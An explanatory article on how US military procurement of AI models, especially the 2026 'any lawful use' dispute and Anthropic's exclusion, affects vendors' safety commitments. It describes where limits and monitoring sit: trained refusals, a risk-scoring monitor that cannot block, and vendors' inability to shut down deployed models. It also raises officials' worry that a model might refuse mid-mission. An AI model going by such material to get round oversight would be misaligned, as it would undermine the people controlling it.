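# How government direction of military AI procurement affects vendors' safety commitments

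## How armed forces buy AI models and where a vendor's limits sit

Military AI procurement is the purchase of artificial intelligence by armed forces, usually from private companies. Since 2024, US defense and intelligence agencies have used general-purpose large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text and, given access to other software, can carry out tasks on their own. The companies that develop the models also sell them to the public and publish limits on how customers may use them. Those limits prohibit some uses that a military customer may want.

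That conflict became public in early 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided Anthropic's lawsuit over the exclusion.

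A vendor is a company that supplies a model to a government, directly or through another contractor. Its safety commitments are the limits and procedures it has publicly said it will follow, covering how customers use a model, how the model behaves or how the company develops it. How far a government can override such a commitment depends a good deal on who controls the model once it is running.

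### From the developer to a classified network

A model usually reaches military users through several companies. The developer trains it. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google, runs it on servers that the government has approved. A prime contractor, the firm holding the main contract with the government, builds it into software that officers and analysts already use. Claude took this route in November 2024, when it became available on the contractor Palantir's data analytics platform, running on AWS servers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, treats the Pentagon's later direct agreement with Anthropic as separate from the Palantir arrangement.

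FedRAMP, a government-wide program, authorizes cloud services for federal use, and the Pentagon grades them on its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work. Level 6 systems hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. FedScoop noted that AI companies have tended to partner with cloud providers that already hold FedRAMP approval. Even so, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave it a top secret facility clearance.

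The model the military uses may differ from the public one. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a government-specific model. Such a model is a version of a commercial model that the developer has altered for national security customers, usually so that it refuses less. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Once installed, the model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Updating it requires training a new model to replace it. The district court took these details from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The declaration comes from an interested party, but the government did not rebut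 it and relied on part of it.

The legal form of the purchase also affects what a vendor can ask for. The most common form, according to Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, is a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook (*What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Washington Technology, 2026). Part 12 treats AI as ordinary commercial software and limits the government's power to impose terms that are not customary in the marketplace, so a vendor that restricts all its customers can try to restrict the Pentagon too. In a longer paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that the more serious failure is the government's inability to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys this way, and that the public debate has focused on the wrong question.

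### Four places for a limit

A vendor can place a limit in the model's training, in the filters and monitoring around the model, in its usage policy, or in the signed contract.

Training leads a model to refuse some requests. These refusals continue when the model runs on a classified network, without anyone enforcing them. The vendor cannot tighten them remotely, and a user cannot waive them by pointing to a contract. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. A military customer that dislikes a model's refusals can reject the model in testing or ask for another version.

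Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has raised the possibility that a model learns during a mission what its operators are doing "and it stops working" (Defense One, 2026). The worry has some basis, because even a static model, which cannot change over weeks of use, could refuse a particular request once the context made the purpose plain. Anthropic's executives, by contrast, say this unpredictability is why they must set limits. Training a prohibition into a model is also unreliable, because models sometimes depart from what their developers intended, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

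Only the party that operates filters and monitoring can use them to enforce limits. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so only the government and its contractors can act on them. A vendor that keeps the model on its own cloud can keep control of its safeguards. The main example is OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks. Tillipman suggests that OpenAI's control over the deployment and its safety systems may constrain the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. That holds only if OpenAI is willing to use those controls against such a large customer.

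A usage policy is the vendor's written list of what customers may and may not do, and it binds them only as a contract term. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those were Anthropic's two red lines, meaning uses that a vendor says it will not permit under any contract. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

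The signed contract determines whether the usage policy applies. In principle either party can enforce the contract by complaining, suing or ending the deal, but a vendor first has to learn of a breach, and on a classified network it depends on what the customer or the prime contractor chooses to tell it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Asking questions is also risky. After an Anthropic executive raised one operation with a software supplier, Michael cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. A vendor probably has the most leverage over its next model, since the Pentagon needs its cooperation to get it.

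### How political leaders steer the buying

The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this "regulation by contract" and judges it flexible but profoundly inadequate.

The most direct way for a government to override a vendor's usage limits is to require a contract clause. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the vendor's usage policy says. It removes limits that exist only in written terms but doesn't change the model, which may still refuse a lawful request because of its training. A buyer that wants full use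 therefore also has to negotiate over the model's behavior. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found contract wording of this kind, though OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft that never took effect.

The criteria a military uses to choose AI models affect vendors before there is any contract to amend. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* recommends that governments use purchasing to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements, because this shapes a system's design before anyone deploys it. Selection criteria can also favor models with fewer limits. In early 2026 Hegseth said, with Anthropic in mind, that his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

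Exclusion removes a supplier altogether. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department bar a source from its national security systems. Congress wrote the law behind these designations in 2010 with sabotage and malicious code in mind. The law does not let the secretary bar a company from other agencies or order every defense contractor to drop it. Anthropic said as soon as Hegseth announced the measure that he could not give contractors such an order, and the government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis. An exclusion can do damage before a court rules on it. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about staying associated with it.

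Legal compulsion, by contrast, forces a company to supply. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. He did not carry out the threat. An order could have overridden the usage policy at once, but a model that refused certain tasks would have kept refusing them until someone retrained it.

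The government's remaining source of leverage is that it can buy from a rival, and each vendor that accepts its terms makes it easier to drop one that does not. Hegseth told Anthropic at the same meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. This was less true for classified work than for the market in general. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that, as of early March 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI were not yet in use on classified systems. People who spoke to Defense One estimated that replacing Claude would take twelve months or longer, while a defense official expected more models on the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, before summer. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that on May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks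 and left Anthropic out.

### The prototype agreements of July 2025

The four leading American vendors in these disputes started from nearly the same contract. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The office did not say which missions it had in mind. xAI received the same ceiling even though its chatbot Grok had just drawn scrutiny for racist and antisemitic output, as *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted.

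These were prototype "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing regulations and leave more of the terms to negotiation. Anthropic said its agreement would run for two years, and advertised its "strict usage policies" as a reason Claude suited sensitive national security work. The Pentagon did not object to those policies in its announcement.

The ceiling overstates the money committed. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) shows $1,999,998 committed to each company at the time of award, one percent of the maximum. OpenAI's total was still about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, according to *HQ08832590012*, a HigherGov page of federal award data. The Pentagon may have paid for other work through other contracts. Still, losing one of these agreements would have cost a vendor little. The pressure came from the full exclusion, which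 Anthropic estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars.

The terms were not public until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on Pentagon strategy and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers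 and policy experts from each company would join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games.

The agreements also require "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own future models so that the Pentagon can avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". Khlaaf thinks the companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and focus on risks that make the companies look good, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf wants independent assessment instead. The conflict of interest is real, since a vendor has reasons to play down any danger that would lose it a sale. But the Pentagon also tests Claude models itself before using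 them, which provides a check independent of the vendor, although the public cannot inspect it.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, objects to engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Goodfriend also says the documents cast doubt on the limits that vendors claim to have set, because the companies announced firm red lines long after signing up to build "autonomous systems". But the contract language refers more vaguely to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and an autonomous system need not be a weapon. Anthropic's Pentagon usage policy had also prohibited lethal autonomous warfare all along. Goodfriend's evidence better supports the objection to close collaboration. These vendors were advising the Pentagon and adapting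 their models to its needs, so it is hard to see them as sellers of a finished product who were surprised by its military use.

Later amendments added deliverables to the agreements, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the companies built or whether any of it involved uses restricted by their published limits. The Intercept reports that Anthropic broke with the Pentagon while negotiating these amendments. The district court traces the break to the fall of 2025, when the two sides began discussing Claude's deployment on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions.

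## The January 2026 Pentagon AI strategy and its "any lawful use" clause

The "any lawful use" clause comes from two sentences in a six-page memorandum that is mostly about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth signed the memorandum, the Department of War's AI strategy, on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and launched seven "pace-setting projects" to show how fast he expected it to move. One is GenAI.mil, through which three million civilian and military personnel would get leading commercial models at all classification levels. Another develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The same clause therefore has to cover both routine office work and the planning of strikes.

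### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services. In a speech three days later, he defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department employs securely and within the law, according to a law-firm analysis on LexBlog. The analysis interpreted the policy as allowing no usage limits beyond those in statute. Hegseth's wording allows slightly more limits, since "lawful" use would normally also have to comply with the Constitution, treaties and binding regulations.

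The phrase "any contract" is broad enough to cover a prime contractor's software that contains another company's model. The prime contractor would then need the developer's permission for any lawful use of the model. The phrase may not cover the July 2025 prototype agreements, because they are "other transactions," which are not procurement contracts in the legal sense. In ordinary commercial purchases, a vendor that restricts all its customers can argue under Part 12 that the clause is not customary. Changing an existing contract usually requires the vendor's consent. Hegseth could order his officials to ask for the clause, but they still had to negotiate it with vendors.

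In the same passage, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the CDAO 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion in choosing models. He did not define ideological tuning, so an official who dislikes a model's refusals could argue that they interfere with its ability to answer, even though a refusal is not a false answer. A vendor could therefore lose a sale because of how it trained its model, even if its usage policy contained no restrictions.

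The Pentagon issued guidance on this part in an October 20 memorandum from its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, with templates for buying "truth-seeking" and neutral language models (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers use the templates to choose which documents a vendor must submit and to write the requirement into solicitations and contracts. The templates carry out an order that Trump signed in July 2025. Under that order, developers should not build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. That exception may protect a vendor that publishes the values it trains into its models. The templates call for paperwork, but they do not show whether the CDAO ever produced the benchmarks.

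Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange deliveries so that new models reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this another primary criterion for future purchases. The deadline limits the time for testing before operational use and for any extra training of a government-specific version, but not for the vendor's own testing before public release. A vendor that wanted a longer trial for classified work than for public work would score worse than one that did not.

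Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" under Michael that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed. Most of the Pentagon's AI-specific rules are department policy rather than statute, and Hegseth made no exception for safety tests or weapons reviews. It is unclear whether the board could waive a directive signed by the deputy secretary.

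A more technical provision may matter as much to vendors as the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth told program managers to buy AI systems with interfaces open enough for another company to replace a component without the prime contractor's help. Replacing a model then costs less, so its vendor has less leverage to insist on limits on how the model is used.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In the passage on speed, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the match between what a model does and what its developers and users intend. If he meant that, he was arguing that the department should accept models that sometimes do the wrong thing rather than wait for better ones. But he might have meant agreement among military offices, since the surrounding sentences are about cycle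 times and adoption rates.

Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that commercial models improve so quickly that a cautious buyer ends up with old ones, and that operators find faults faster than planners do. He wanted feedback from the field "within days not years". This seems right for most uses of GenAI.mil, where a bad summary wastes an hour and someone corrects it. The argument is much weaker for a strike on the wrong building, which nobody can undo, or for an error that nobody notices because the output looks plausible. Hegseth ranked the risks the same way in all of these cases and did not estimate either one.

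He also ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but no separate measure of errors or harm. He said that future funding would depend mainly on usage and impact. The CDAO ranks projects every month by speed and impact, which gives program managers more reason to field a model than to hold one back.

Trump put more emphasis on testing five months later. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, he called for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. He also wanted the most advanced models in use "without delay". The methods could make the demand for reliability somewhat more concrete, but they still have to fit within Hegseth's 30-day window.

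### The policies it displaced or left standing

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People can switch off a governable system if it behaves in ways they did not intend. Hegseth neither named nor repealed the principles in his memorandum, and Trump did not mention them in his June memorandum, so both documents left them formally in place. But Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took his order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

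The weapons rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision added ethical principles that new weapons programs must follow, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to manage reviews. Experts told the outlet that it imposed no major new limits and mainly turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

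That version was in force when Hegseth signed his strategy, and he did not change it. Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, formally remained in force for five months after Hegseth issued his strategy, because Hegseth could not repeal a presidential order. Trump then rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, which had prohibited uses such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. He told officials to write a replacement governance policy and issue a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the limits that now apply may be secret.

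Trump's memorandum also restricts vendors' technical control over their systems, which Hegseth's clause does not address. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov seems to comply already, since Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. A vendor that runs filters on its own cloud may not comply, because a filter that blocks a request arguably prevents use. The government could approve the filters when it signs the contract, but the wording leaves unclear whether approval excuses blocking as well as modification.

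Trump has also told agencies to terminate, as far as the law allows, contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. This applies to subcontractors too, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through a company like Palantir. Agencies can grant exceptions for mission-critical needs, for up to a year at a time.

### Whether the clause took effect

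It is unclear whether the under secretary had standard wording in place by July 8, what that wording was, or whether a change to the defense acquisition regulations followed. According to the law-firm analysis on LexBlog, the Pentagon had not yet released the language. Harper's account of the October templates covers the neutrality rules and does not mention "any lawful use". That omission is weak evidence that the clause was late, since the department could have issued it separately or kept it in individual contracts. For comparison, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA, which buys for the civilian government, issued its own AI contract rules around October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking.

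The substance of the clause spread before the deadline anyway, through separate negotiations. Anthropic refused it in February. OODA Loop's brief *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* reports that OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard while claiming to keep the same two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on.

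The phrase "any lawful use" does not specify who decides what is lawful. If the rest of the contract does not specify this either, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first, and a vendor that disagrees has to learn of the use and then bring a dispute. Two vendors that both accept "any lawful use" could end up with quite different protection, because a clause could also name particular laws, fix the version that applies, or give the vendor a right to ask for the legal analysis.

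### Location data bought from brokers

Data brokers sell location records from phone apps. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a set covering an American city and uses a language model to link each trace to the phone owner's home, workplace and other places they visit. A vendor's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would probably rule this out, but it is much less certain that the law does.

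The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. The police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records, and the court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to do so.

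Lawyers who agree with the agency argue that the government may buy what any advertiser can buy, and that nobody has been forced to disclose anything. Their opponents reply that the court was protecting the detailed record of a person's movements, which is just as revealing when a broker sells it. The opponents better explain why the court cared about location data, but the agency reads the decision more narrowly, and classified programs follow the agency's reading.

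The Stored Communications Act limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers that collect data from apps. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not take it up.

The executive branch also writes rules for itself, which rank below the statutes. Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence collection, and a Pentagon manual, 5240.01, applies it to defense intelligence offices. The manual treats information that the public can buy as publicly available. It limits how long offices may keep information about Americans and with whom they may share it. It also bars them from collecting such information solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a protest, but the word "solely" leaves room for collection that also has another purpose.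 The president can amend the order, and the defense secretary can change the manual with the attorney general's approval.

Trump's June memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this doesn't settle the dispute over whether the purchase is unlawful. The memorandum also says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, described the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service".

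The government's reading of the clause would therefore permit the analysis in this example, subject to the manual. AI makes the disagreement more important than it was in 2018. The rules mostly govern how an agency acquires and keeps data, rather than how thoroughly it may search what it already holds. A model could build a profile of everyone in such records, whereas a human analyst could follow only a few people.

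### A weapon that selects its own targets

Suppose a drone searches an area, identifies a vehicle as hostile and attacks it without human approval. Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

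The directive does not ban the drone. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive also does not require a "human in the loop," a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy. To build such a weapon, a program must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. A vendor that rules out all such weapons is therefore refusing something that Pentagon policy permits under conditions.

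Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reads the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment. It found no reports of such a weapon, but also no Pentagon statement ruling one out. Some systems count as semi-autonomous only because of how the military chooses to use them. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the Pentagon changed that practice, the drone would count as autonomous without any change to its hardware.

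Weapons must also leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The Pentagon's category "specific target group" is also loose. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's original decision still covers the swarm hunting them down one by one.

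The deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress. The law of armed conflict is harder to change. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and the defense secretary cannot waive it. But it does not specifically prohibit autonomous weapons, and years of United Nations talks have not produced such a prohibition, partly because governments disagree about how to define these weapons.

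For a vendor, the most important uncertainty may be whether a Pentagon directive counts as law under the clause. Officials must follow the directive, but a use that broke it could violate internal policy and still be "lawful", leaving the vendor with no complaint under the contract. The contract could address this by incorporating the directive as it stood on a certain date. Otherwise, the vendor's protection would change whenever the Pentagon revised the directive.

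A language model is also more likely to be used to sort intelligence and propose targets for an officer's approval than to control a weapon. The directive's definitions fit this use poorly because they concern the weapon system. Under them, the weapon is semi-autonomous because the officer has selected the target, even though the officer may have only seconds to check a long list. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that concern from a September hearing in Washington. A contract that prohibited only "autonomous weapons" could also miss this use, so the gap is not unique to the Pentagon's clause.

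### The dispute over who sets the limits

The practical argument for the clause is that the same military platforms will run models from several vendors. If each vendor set its own usage policy, an officer might be allowed to use one model for a task but not another, and a vendor could change its policy halfway through a program. A single rule avoids both problems. But this only justifies having the same rule for every vendor, not "any lawful use" in particular, since the Pentagon could have required them all to accept the same short list of prohibited uses.

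Supporters also appeal to democratic control. Trump's memorandum refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with elections. Company executives such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have no place in that chain, and voters cannot remove them. This is a serious argument when a vendor wants to override a decision Congress has made. It has less force in the two examples above, where Congress has left the question largely open and the operative rules come from the executive branch. A vendor that declines to supply AI for a particular use also doesn't forbid that use, because the government can buy elsewhere, though this was harder in early 2026, when the other leading vendors were not yet in use on classified systems.

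The other main argument for the clause is predictability, which it only partly provides. It stops a vendor from alleging a breach of its usage policy mid-operation, but the model can still refuse, which was the failure Michael described.

The objection that law lags behind capability is strongest for purchased data, because the legal categories predate tools that can read all of it. The other common objection is that the executive branch can rewrite much of what "lawful" means in practice. Trump removed the 2024 memorandum with one sentence and allowed 90 days for new weapons rules. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, asked Hegseth whether anyone had analyzed the dangers of moving that fast, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and said adversaries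 could trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The United States could lose access to allied bases as a result, he said.

A vendor's usage policy is no more permanent than a directive because the vendor can quickly rewrite it, and Anthropic had already loosened its own for the Pentagon's platform partners. The policy is still a safeguard because the vendor, rather than the Pentagon, controls it, so both have to change their minds before a limit disappears. The "any lawful use" clause removes the vendor's check without replacing it.

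## Anthropic's refusal and its exclusion from military work

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for "any lawful use" terms several months before Hegseth made them department policy. In fall 2025, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told the company to remove every usage restriction. They wanted Claude available to the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

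Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had already worked under both for about two years, during which it cleared the company for top secret work and signed a prototype agreement with it.

### Three months of emails

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Amodei mostly argued from Claude's abilities and limits. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On January 15 he explained his proposed limits in detail and told Michael that they came from knowing how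 the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. In one reply, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic was holding the military hostage. But the offer was less generous than it sounds, because replacing Claude would take a year or more by outside estimates.

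Michael later accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations, but both sides were arguing in public by then. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth had set out his position in his January strategy. Unnamed people familiar with the talks briefed reporters on each side's position. Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails about the "noise".

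### The ultimatum of February 24

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other officials on February 24. The district court relied on Heck's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

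At the end, he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

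Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, saw a contradiction between the threats, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a threat to it. The threats are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon was worried about dependence, since a department that relies heavily on one supplier may want either firm control over it or no reliance on it at all. But the finding Hegseth threatened to make is about sabotage, and a company forced to supply its product has more reason to sabotage it than one free to leave.

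Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department rather than private companies makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He wrote that the technology could not yet be used safely and reliably for some purposes, and that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values. He concluded that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

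### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get military supplies ahead of civilian buyers. Hegseth would probably have relied on Title I, which lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defense and perform it ahead of other work. Presidents have delegated this power to federal agencies, and the Pentagon routinely uses it by attaching a priority rating to an order. Commerce Department regulations normally require a supplier to accept a rated order, and willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

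If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a rated order for Claude Gov, requiring faster delivery or more capacity would have been an ordinary use of the Defense Production Act. It is much less certain that the order could also have removed the usage policy, because Title I governs which orders come first and barely addresses the other terms of a sale.

A government lawyer could argue that the power to require "acceptance" of a contract must include some power over its contents, since a supplier could otherwise defeat any order by attaching conditions to it. Anthropic would have had a good reply, because the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The company has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeals court case. The government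 could answer that "terms of sale" means terms such as price and payment. It could add that Anthropic had already written a looser policy for military users, so its terms were not very regular.

An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been even harder to defend. A supplier may decline an order for something it does not supply, and a model retrained in this way is arguably a different product. Anthropic might also have claimed that the government was compelling speech by dictating the values it trains into a model.

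Hegseth never issued an order, so no court had to choose between these readings. The Act seems better suited to making Anthropic supply more of Claude than to changing the terms on which it does so. The threat may have worked anyway, since Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution, or at least a fast and expensive lawsuit, to find out which reading was right.

### The orders and the formal designation

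At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. But he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that time.

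A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic argued that nobody who feared imminent sabotage would have required it to continue. The Pentagon could reply that removing a tool in the middle of operations is also risky, but the claim of an emergency still looks weak.

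Civilian agencies immediately began cutting off Anthropic's products. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI service that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

Michael finished the Pentagon's written justification, a four-page risk memorandum, on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The Pentagon also canceled its two-year prototype agreement with the company.

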